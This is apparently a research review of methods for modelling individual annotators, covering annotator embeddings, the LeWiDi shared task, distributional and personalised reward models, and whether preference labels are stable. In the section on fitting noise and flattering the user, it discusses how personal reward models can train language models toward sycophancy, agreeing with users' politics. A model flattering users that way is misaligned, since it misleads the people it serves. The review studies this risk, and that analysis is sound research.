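The vector u_j starts with random values, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the model. In BERT-base, it adds 768 parameters per annotator and makes each text one token longer. The attention layers combine u_j with every word, so the same vector can raise the predicted chance of "hateful" for slurs and lower it for ordinary swearing.

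The vector has to be new. When Deng and colleagues added the annotator's identifier to the text as ordinary characters, accuracy on a sentiment corpus fell from 47.1% to 39.2%. The user token, by contrast, often beat more complicated methods in Sarumi and colleagues' comparison on seven corpora.

The place where the vector enters also matters. Mokhberian and colleagues add an annotator vector f_j to BERT's output, just before the shared output layer. If that layer is a single linear one, then

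W(h(x) + f_j) + b = (W h(x) + b) + W f_j.

The last term doesn't depend on the text. With two labels, it moves the score of every post up or down by the same amount, so it can describe an annotator who is stricter or more lenient than others but not one who objects to different things. Still, the method scored 69.7 on MultiDomain Agreement, better than either separate layers or the model without annotators. When labels are scarce, estimating how strict someone is seems to work better than trying to learn everything about how they label.

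Deng and colleagues add their annotator vector at the start of BERT's input instead, where it can interact with the words. They also weight it by how well it fits the text. If s is the average of the text's input vectors and e_j is the annotator's vector, the weight is

α = (W_s s) · (W_a e_j),

and the model adds α e_j to the token that opens the text. W_s and W_a are matrices learned in training. Suppose they turn the annotator's vector into (0.5, 2). A text that becomes (1, 0) gets a weight of 0.5, and one that becomes (0, 1) gets a weight of 2, so the annotator's identity has more influence on how the model labels the second text.

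### Vectors computed from past labels

Deng and colleagues also built a second vector, the annotation embedding, from the labels an annotator has already given. Each possible label has a learned vector, and the annotation embedding is the average of these vectors over the annotator's other items. Someone who marks 30% of tweets offensive gets

0.3 × (vector for "offensive") + 0.7 × (vector for "not offensive").

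So the embedding stores only how often an annotator uses each label, not which texts they used it for. Deng and colleagues plotted these embeddings for MultiDomain Agreement and suggested that the spectrum they found reflected the annotators' political attitudes. But with two labels, the formula puts every annotator on a straight line between two points, regardless of their politics.

Label frequencies can still be very informative. The sentiment corpus has 1,481 annotators, who each labelled about 41 texts on a five-point scale. Always guessing an annotator's most common label, without looking at the text, was right 49.5% of the time, slightly more often than BERT was from the text alone (47.1%). Adding both kinds of embedding raised BERT's accuracy to 64.6%.

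Four annotators labelled one sentence about age discrimination −1, 0, −2 and −2, where −2 is the most negative. The text-only model predicted −1 for all of them, and the model with both embeddings predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2. Deng and colleagues say the embeddings make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Their formula gives about 2.9 million parameters for this corpus, or 2.6% of BERT's 110 million, which is still small.

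*AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) uses collaborative topic regression, a method from recommendation systems that takes into account the texts as well as users' ratings. The method finds topics in a collection of texts and gives each user a vector of preferences over those topics. Yin and colleagues treated annotators as users and "hateful" labels as ratings, so an annotator with a large value for a topic is likely to flag posts about it.

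AnnoBERT represents each annotator with a vector of ten numbers, fitted before the main model is trained. Fitting ran for 100 rounds on a single processor. It took over three hours for a corpus with only six annotators, at 2 minutes a round, and over 18 hours for one with only 20, at 11 minutes a round. The model then averages the vectors of annotators who gave a post the same label and joins the average to BERT's output. In testing, it predicts the annotators' combined label for each post, so the results don't show how well it would predict any one annotator's label.

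Sarumi and colleagues' composite embedding uses the texts directly. A pretrained model turns each text x into a vector e(x). Let P_j be the texts that annotator j marked positive, for instance as hateful, and N_j the texts they marked negative. The composite embedding is

c_j = [ mean of e(x) over P_j ‖ mean of e(x) over N_j ],

where ‖ means that the second list of numbers follows the first. Suppose the text vectors have only two numbers, one for hostility towards a group and one for swearing. (Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers, and few of these have such a clear meaning.) An annotator labels four posts:

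| Post | Text vector | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | hateful |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | hateful |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.8) | not hateful |
| 4 | (0.0, 0.6) | not hateful |

The hateful posts average (0.8, 0.2) and the others average (0.1, 0.7), so c_j = (0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7). An annotator who minds swearing and ignores hostility would give the opposite labels and get (0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.2). Sarumi and colleagues use c_j as the starting value of an annotator token, which training then adjusts.

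The averages drop the label frequencies that the annotation embedding keeps, so someone who flags half of all posts can have the same composite embedding as someone who flags one in fifty. The composite embedding also depends on which posts the annotator received, and it is undefined for anyone who has never used one of the labels.

### The 2025 shared task and prompted language models

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions for models that learn from unaggregated labels. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) describes an entry to the 2023 edition that predicted individual annotators' labels. It did not beat an ordinary BERT on the official measure. The team argued that their model was still preferable because it captured different opinions, and that the measure was flawed because it scored only the overall level of disagreement.

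The third edition scored predictions of individual annotators' labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks on four corpora. Participants predicted the distribution of labels on each item in Task A and the label that each named annotator gave in Task B.

The Task B score measures error, so lower is better. For yes-or-no labels, it is the share of an item's annotators whose label the system got wrong, averaged over items. For rating scales, it is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the length of the scale. For one item, four annotators rated how similar in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are, from −5 to 5, and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. A system that predicted 0 for all four would score (1 + 3 + 5 + 4) / (4 × 10) = 0.325. One that predicted −2, −2, 4 and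 4 would score 0.075. Because the scores average over items, annotators who labelled many items affect the score more.

The table shows the top three systems, and a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label.

| Corpus and question | Annotators | Baseline | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus: how sarcastic is the response? | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
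| MultiPICo: is the reply ironic? | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase: do two questions mean the same? | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| VariErr NLI: does a statement follow from a text? | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

The systems in first and second place, Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, were large language models that received an annotator's past labels in the prompt. DeMeVa used ten examples per annotator, while Opt-ICL used as many as would fit. Opt-ICL was also trained further, first on over 40 corpora with disagreement and then on each competition corpus. When the Opt-ICL team tested these parts separately, the annotator's examples brought large gains on every corpus, but the training on other corpora helped only on irony. The DeMeVa team reported that fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, worked about as well as prompting on sarcasm.

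twinhter, a BERT-based system trained on pairs of text and annotator, won on the two corpora with four annotators. Those annotators labelled nearly every item and also explained their labels in writing, and all three systems used the explanations. Most preference corpora don't have so much information about each person.

The irony corpus has the most items, and its annotators gave about 186 labels each on average. Only Opt-ICL did significantly better than the baseline on it, getting 28.9% of labels wrong compared with the baseline's 31.6%. A team led by Sarumi entered a system with special tokens for annotators' identities, demographics and labelling behaviour, but it didn't beat the baseline on any of the four corpora.

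Individual predictions also proved useful for Task A. All three top systems predicted each annotator's label first and calculated the distribution from those predictions.

### Annotators the model has never seen

Every annotator in the LeWiDi test sets also appeared in the training data. A deployed model would often have to make predictions for people who didn't label anything, and an identifier can't help with that. A new annotator's identifier is arbitrary, and its vector still has its random initial values because no label has ever adjusted it. An output layer added for a new annotator is untrained for the same reason.

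Deng and colleagues tested this by training on 70% of the annotators and predicting the labels of the rest. On sentiment, text-only BERT reached 43.9%, but adding the annotator embedding lowered this to 40.8% and adding the annotation embedding lowered it to 37.0%. On the four other corpora with many annotators, the embeddings made little difference or did slightly worse. Deng and colleagues fairly describe this loss as minimal to none, but the embeddings also brought no real gain for new annotators.

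The methods differ more once a newcomer has given a few labels.

| Method | What describes one annotator | What a newcomer's labels allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output layer (Davani and colleagues) | 1,538 parameters, for two labels | Training a new layer |
| User token | One vector of 768 parameters | Training a new vector |
| Annotation embedding (Deng and colleagues) | The share of each label | Computing the embedding, without training |
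| Topic preferences (Yin and colleagues) | Ten numbers | Fitting ten numbers to the existing topics |
| Composite embedding (Sarumi and colleagues) | Two average text vectors, adjusted in training | Computing a starting value, if both labels occur |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | The examples themselves | Prediction without training |

### Demographic attributes and individual histories

Collectors can ask a new annotator for their age, gender or nationality before they label anything, and wouldn't need a labelling history if these attributes predicted labels well. Sarumi and colleagues cite Deng and colleagues for the finding that demographic features are not enough to model disagreement, but that study's evidence is limited. Only one of its five corpora with many annotators, the sentiment corpus, came with public demographic data. Deng and colleagues sorted its annotators into five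 clusters by their annotation embeddings and found that the most common demographic features differed between clusters. Labelling habits and demographics were therefore related, but this result doesn't show how well one would predict the other.

The shared task provides more direct evidence. For Opt-ICL, the annotator's own labels made a large difference and demographic information a negligible one. The McMaster team built a RoBERTa model around demographic attributes and did see improvements, mostly from nationality and ethnicity. These results are compatible if demographics help a system that has little other information about a person but add almost nothing once it has their labels. The twinhter team saw stronger benefits from annotator information on the corpora with few annotators. With only four annotators, the combination of age, gender, nationality and education may be enough to identify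 each person.

Demographics may be a poor substitute. Mokhberian and colleagues cite a study in which amateur annotators mislabelled content as racist or sexist more often than people with a background in feminist and anti-racist activism, which a standard demographic form wouldn't record. Yin and colleagues add that crowdsourcing platforms often don't verify identity, so the answers on these forms may be wrong.

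### What changes when the label is a preference

In a hate speech corpus, annotators differ partly in how readily they call something hateful, and several of these methods work largely by measuring that tendency. Preference pairs have no equivalent if the collector shuffles the two responses and allows no ties. Someone who picks the left-hand response 60% of the time has a position bias, which doesn't show what they like. An annotation embedding would therefore contain almost nothing useful. Mokhberian and colleagues' shift would cancel out in a Bradley-Terry model, because it would add the same amount to both responses' scores. A method for preference labels has to learn which qualities a person likes, so the annotator's vector must interact with the text. Averaging the chosen responses and the rejected ones would probably be a way to adapt the composite embedding.

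Among these experiments, Deng and colleagues' test on a humour corpus is the closest to predicting preference labels. The corpus's 1,059 annotators chose the funnier of two texts or declared a tie. BERT predicted 54.3% of individual labels correctly from the texts alone, 56.7% with annotation embeddings and 58.2% with annotator embeddings. With both, accuracy fell to 53.9%.

The gain of about four points from annotator embeddings could reflect differences in people's sense of humour, but some of it may come from how readily they declare a tie. Always guessing each annotator's most common label was right 45.7% of the time, compared with 41.6% for always guessing the most common label in the whole corpus, so annotators differed in how they used the three options. They gave 133 labels each on average, several times as many as the annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference.

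## Reward models for annotators who want different things

Suppose half of a corpus's annotators like detailed responses and half like brief ones. When response A is the longer of a pair, those who like detail have a score gap of +2 and choose A 88% of the time, while those who like brevity have a gap of −2 and choose it 12% of the time. Overall, annotators choose A half the time, so the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of 0, as it would if every annotator were indifferent. Training a language model on these scores therefore doesn't push it towards either length, even though every annotator has a preference.

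Anonymous choices on a pair can't show whether annotators are divided or indifferent, however many there are, because each choice is A with probability 0.5 in both cases. A second label from the same annotator helps. If annotators are divided over length, one person judging two such pairs will make the same choice about length 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent. Strength ratings can help even without annotator identifiers, because divided annotators will often mark A or B as much better, while indifferent ones should mostly mark ties and slight preferences.

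### How a single score combines conflicting preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. It proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on unlimited labels for randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats each of the alternatives. Borda count is a voting rule that depends on how often people prefer a response but not on how strongly they prefer it.

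Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But if everyone chooses the response that benefits them more, 80% of the labels favour the response that omits the grant, and the reward model gives that response the higher score.

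If the low-income students gained only 3 units, the average would be −0.2, but the labels would be the same. No method could distinguish these cases using only the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result and warn developers not to treat learned scores as average benefits. They also note that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences, so an annotator who understood the system might gain influence by lying.

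### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how often real annotators are divided, and over what. Their analysis is the source of the claim, repeated by Xu and colleagues, that error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements. With the help of the original collectors, they released the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's are divided.

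The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each corpus and listed ten sources of disagreement in four classes. Three of them then categorised 50 more pairs from each corpus. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. A pair can have several sources, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
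| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
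| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The researchers worked out these shares by reading the responses, without asking the annotators. One pair in the length category has a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Annotators may well have disagreed about length, but careless choices would also have produced a split. The table is therefore better evidence of how the responses differed than of why annotators chose them.

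Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models can distinguish pairs that divided annotators from pairs on which they agreed. They trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama 3 8B, once on majority labels and once on every individual label. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it favoured on held-out pairs.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
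| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators marked a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Divided | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones, and they gave ties noticeably lower probabilities. They therefore treated division as consensus. The example about length would predict a different mistake, since the Bradley-Terry model there treats division as indifference. One possible reason is that tied responses tend to resemble each other, while divided ones differ in obvious ways that the model has learned to reward.

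The researchers also measured how well the size of the score gap identifies divided pairs, using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49. A language model judge also failed to distinguish the two kinds of pairs on MultiPref, where it named a winner for 74% of the divided pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

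*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a related weakness in a small test of 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the average estimate with a reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer but only 0.57 for prompts with several.

Their remedy estimates disagreement by sampling ten votes on each training pair from Llama 3 70B. If v of the ten votes favour response A, the margin is m = |v − 5| / 5, and the training loss is

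loss = −log σ(g − m),

where g is the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. A unanimous vote gives m = 1 and pushes the scores further apart, while an even vote gives the ordinary loss. The correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose to 0.63, and the correlation on the others stayed at 0.80. But the votes came from a language model, and the researchers compared the results with three people's guesses about the public.

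### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional reward models give each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In the mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, a network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the score is a random draw from a normal distribution with those values. Then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

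where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability much as σ does. If the means are two points apart and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 3, it wins 68% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of each label.

Their categorical version instead predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. It can describe a response that half the annotators love and half dislike, which a normal distribution can't do because it has only one peak.

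Neither version can learn much from a single evenly split pair. In the normal version, two responses with equal means each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, whatever their standard deviations. Evidence about spread has to come from comparisons with other responses, because a divisive response sometimes beats responses with a much higher mean and sometimes loses to responses with a much lower one.

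Siththaranjan and colleagues measure the total effect of hidden context with

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²),

which is the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 when the researchers combined them without saying which was which. So the method did detect a conflict that they knew was there.

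They also used the spread to make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A categorical model that ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness labels was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

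But the conflict in HH-RLHF is between two sets of instructions, and disagreement among annotators given the same instructions is harder to detect. When Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model with the original loss, its AUROC for detecting divided pairs was 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. Its accuracy on individual MultiPref labels was 53.3%, compared with 64.8% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels.

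Zhang and colleagues improved the method by also training on ties and strength ratings, and by letting an annotator's scores for two similar responses rise and fall together. This restored accuracy to the Bradley-Terry level and gave an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model trained on HelpSteer2's individual ratings of each response reached 0.65, the best result in the comparison. It does better than guessing but would still misrank about a third of such pairs.

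### Why the spread needs anchors

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give one reason why the spread is hard to learn. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by a positive number c. The formula's input becomes

(cμ_A − cμ_B) / √(c²s_A² + c²s_B²) = (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²),

so every predicted choice stays the same. Preference labels therefore can't show whether a standard deviation is 1 or 10.

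A convention can settle the similar ambiguity in the reliability parameter β, but it is less useful here. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so in principle each prompt could have its own c and the model would fit the labels equally well. Comparing the spreads on two prompts might then not show which prompt is more divisive. A network that uses the same weights for all prompts can't vary c as freely, but its estimates then depend on its design as well as the labels.

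The remedy is to ask about each response separately. Fang and colleagues set two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which roughly separate bad, normal and good responses. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response's score exceeds each threshold, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people put a response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, which gives s = 2 and μ = 1. If everyone had put it above the lower threshold and half had put it above the upper one, μ would still be 1 but s would be close to 0. Two anchors are enough because they give two equations for the two unknowns, μ and s.

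In the experiments, Fang and colleagues generated these anchor labels automatically instead of collecting them from people. They scored each response with an outside reward model or a DeepSeek V4 model as judge, then divided the scores at two cut-off points. They trained on the anchors and the human preference labels together. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks for models built from Llama 3.2 3B.

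| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench | Trained on MultiPref: PPE-P | Trained on HelpSteer3: RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, shares of votes | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, anchors from DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

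Adding a spread without anchors made little difference, as expected from the proof. Adding anchors clearly improved results on RewardBench but helped little on PPE-P, where the anchored model trained on MultiPref did slightly worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model. Some of the improvement may come from DeepSeek's quality judgments, which the models without anchors did not receive.

The machine-made anchors also weaken the link between the predicted spread and human disagreement. Each response gets one fixed answer for each threshold, rather than the share of people who would place the response above it. The fitted spread therefore partly reflects how hard it is to predict the judge's score from the text, and benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether the spread matches how much people differ. Collectors could measure human disagreement by asking several annotators whether each response is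 bad, normal or good.

### Giving each annotator a position

Even an accurate spread doesn't show which annotators would prefer a response. Personalised reward models are designed to predict this. They give each annotator a position in a space of possible tastes, and the scores depend on that position. The positions come from past labels, as do the annotator embeddings used in text classification.

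Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent the position by a vector z:

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)).

Nobody observes z, so a second network, the encoder, reads several labelled pairs from one annotator and estimates a probability distribution q(z) over their possible positions. Training maximises

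average of log P(the annotator's labels | z) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The average is over positions drawn from q(z). The KL term measures how far q(z) is from a fixed starting distribution p(z), so it discourages the encoder from inferring more about an annotator than their labels justify. To place a new annotator, the system runs a few of their labelled pairs through the encoder, without retraining. If the resulting distribution is wide, the system can choose the next pair to narrow it.

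The KL term can also make the method fail. If the shared part of the model already predicts most labels, z improves the predictions only slightly, and the encoder can do better on the objective by returning p(z) whatever the annotator's labels are. The model then reverts to a single reward for all annotators. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happens when labels are sparse and the reward network is very flexible. To prevent it, they pair each annotator with an artificial one who makes the opposite choices, and use the pair to guide the encoder.

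PAL, one of the methods compared in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), represents each annotator's ideal response as a weighted mixture of a few typical positions, called prototypes. A response scores higher the closer its vector's direction is to that of the annotator's ideal. To place a new annotator, PAL estimates the weight of each prototype.

*LoRe* (2025) builds everyone's scores from a small set of shared reward functions, R₁ to R_K, known as a low-rank reward basis. Annotator j has a weight for each function:

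r_j(x, y) = w_j1 R₁(x, y) + … + w_jK R_K(x, y).

Suppose one reward function scores detail and another scores warmth. Response A scores 3 for detail and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 1 for detail and 4 for warmth. An annotator who weights detail at 0.8 and warmth at 0.2 gives A a total of 2.4 and B a total of 1.6, and so chooses A 69% of the time. With the weights reversed, the totals are 0.6 and 3.4, and the annotator chooses A 6% of the time. Real reward functions are learned in training and may not correspond to qualities that are this easy to name.

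For a new annotator, the system keeps the reward functions fixed and finds the weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on that person's few labels. With eight functions, it estimates eight numbers, compared with 768 for a user token in BERT-base. But each label is only a choice between two responses, and five labels can't determine eight weights. *LoRe* requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) instead penalises large weights, and uses the uncertainty in the annotator's estimated weights to choose the next pair to label.

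### Tests on real annotators

Poddar and colleagues report that their method predicted preferences 10–25% better than earlier ones on language data. But Zhang and colleagues point out that this work simulated disagreement from features and frequencies that the researchers chose. Such tests show that a method can recover strong, consistent differences, but not that real annotators differ this way.

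Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested personalised models on labels from real people. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a preference corpus with 15,000 participants in five countries. Their model resembles *LoRe* but allows negative weights and divides each annotator's weights into two parts:

w_j = w̄ + δ_j,

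where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_j is personal. Setting every δ_j to zero leaves a shared reward model, so the researchers could measure exactly what the personal part adds.

The personal part of the model added almost nothing for 200 annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. The full model predicted about 67% of held-out labels correctly, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model it started from, but removing the personal part changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same for annotators with at least 250 pairs, and when the researchers removed the penalty that kept the personal weights small.

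They also fitted the shared part on 140 annotators and then estimated personal weights for 60 new ones. The table compares these results with those from two tests in which the researchers had built in the differences between annotators.

| Annotators | Labelled pairs for each annotator | Shared model | Personal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New, from Community Alignment | 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
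| New, from Community Alignment | 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| New, from Community Alignment | 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| New, from Community Alignment | 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |
| Simulated, with conflicting tastes | 240, including test pairs | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| PRISM responses with two opposed tastes added | 15 | 57.3% | 87.7% |

On the unmodified PRISM labels, a model fitted to one annotator predicted that annotator's choices no better than a model fitted to somebody else, so the gains seen with simulated users did not persist. A shortage of labels is a less likely explanation, because 15 pairs per annotator were enough to recover a strong difference on PRISM's own responses, as the last row shows.

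The PRISM control, however, tested only a taste that the embeddings could represent by construction. The added taste was a direction in the embeddings, the vectors of 4,096 numbers that stand for each response. If the embeddings don't record what annotators care about in a simple form, the model would miss it however many labels it had. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist. Even among the simulated annotators, the method matched only about half to their own tastes.

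The study also found a bug in the released code for *LoRe*, whose results had been among the most impressive. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a Python list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. *LoRe*'s developers told them privately that the bug had affected the published figures.

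Results from other groups are less direct. *PEBS* (2026), which adjusts a reward model's scores for each annotator, starts from a shared model trained on about 19 PRISM pairs per person. That model reached 64.0% on 278 unseen annotators, which is a useful baseline for any personalised model on PRISM. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* compared several personalised models, including PAL, *LoRe* and the method of Poddar and colleagues, with a ranker that needs no labelled pairs from the user. On all three datasets, the ranker matched the strongest of the models that use factorized or inferred rewards to within noise. It chose among responses that a language model had written with the user's profile in the prompt, so the profile may have made preference labels unnecessary.

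### Fitting noise and flattering the user

One objection to personalised models is that they treat chance patterns in an annotator's choices as preferences. An annotator who chooses the longer response in four of five pairs might prefer longer responses, or might have had four unrelated reasons. In the corrected comparison on Community Alignment, for example, *LoRe* fitted 99.5% of its training labels but predicted only 61% of held-out ones, fewer than the pretrained model did. It did almost as well as the pretrained model with a single reward function, and fell behind only when it had more functions to fit.

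A penalty on the personal weights largely prevents the damage by keeping the model close to the shared scores unless a person's labels justify larger differences. On the corpora that Eldagla and colleagues tested, the penalty made the personalised model safe to use but no more accurate than the shared one.

Flattery is a different problem, because a model can flatter someone by predicting their preferences accurately. If an annotator consistently chooses responses that agree with their politics, a good personal reward model will reward agreement, and a language model trained on it will learn to agree. Held-out accuracy can't reveal this problem, since correctly predicting the annotator's preference for agreement raises the score. A shared reward model can also learn to reward flattery if most annotators like it, but a personal one could reward opposite claims for different people.

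Eldagla and colleagues compared their shared scores with sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear. The pretrained reward model scored against it, while the direction learned from Community Alignment labels had no clear relation to it. This is only weak evidence that human labels remove a safeguard, because the learned direction had little relation to any of the concepts tested, and a concept's direction can change with the language model that wrote the example texts. The comparison also didn't cover personal weights.

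Whether following a preference counts as flattery depends on what the preference is about. Giving someone a shorter answer or fewer headings misleads nobody, and length and format are among the most common sources of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' table. A developer could let the personal weights affect only qualities like these, and check that they never change which response wins when one response is demonstrably false. This would not resolve disagreements over refusals, a large source of disagreement in MultiPref, because the developer may have decided to override a user's wish to get an answer.

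## The view that many labels do not record a settled preference

Reward models are trained as if each label shows what an annotator wanted, whether they model one set of shared preferences or a separate set for each person. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should test this assumption before they model individual annotators or combine their labels. An annotator who is required to pick a response must do so even if both seem equally good, and the resulting label looks the same in the corpus as one that reflects a real preference.

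If many labels do not record a settled preference, methods that estimate reliability assume correct answers that don't exist, and personalised models treat random choices as tastes. This could explain why personal weights added nothing for the real annotators whom Eldagla and colleagues studied, although the same result would occur if those annotators mostly wanted the same things.

### Converse, Slovic and four kinds of label

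The argument comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times had a correlation close to zero. He called these answers non-attitudes. The respondents had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied people who form a preference only when asked, based on whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments from 1971, he and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Similarly, an annotator might favour a brief answer after reading several long-winded ones, then favour a detailed answer the next day.

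Ghafouri and colleagues turn these ideas into four categories, each with its own test and treatment.

| Kind of label | What happened | Test | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference and answered because the task required it | Ask again later: the answer changes | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view on the spot | Reword the item: the answer changes | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
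| Measurement artefact | The annotator misread the task or understood the criterion differently | Look for illogical ratings of clear cases, and compare groups of annotators | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator reported a real value or taste | The answer survives repeats and rewording, and fits the person's other answers | Train on it |

Repeating questions can't catch every artefact. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues would clarify the instructions rather than build a personal model for each annotator, but someone has to notice the misunderstanding first, for instance by interviewing annotators.

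Few researchers collect the repeat labels that these tests need. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a survey of more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics, of which only 56 reported whether annotators gave the same answer twice. Researchers also have not agreed on how long to wait before asking again.

### Counting contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to repeat items, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched them for pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

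These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves, because the researchers matched prompts by the similarity of their embeddings. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In most of the others, the annotator had scored two different answers to the same question, and a preference corpus is meant to record such differences.

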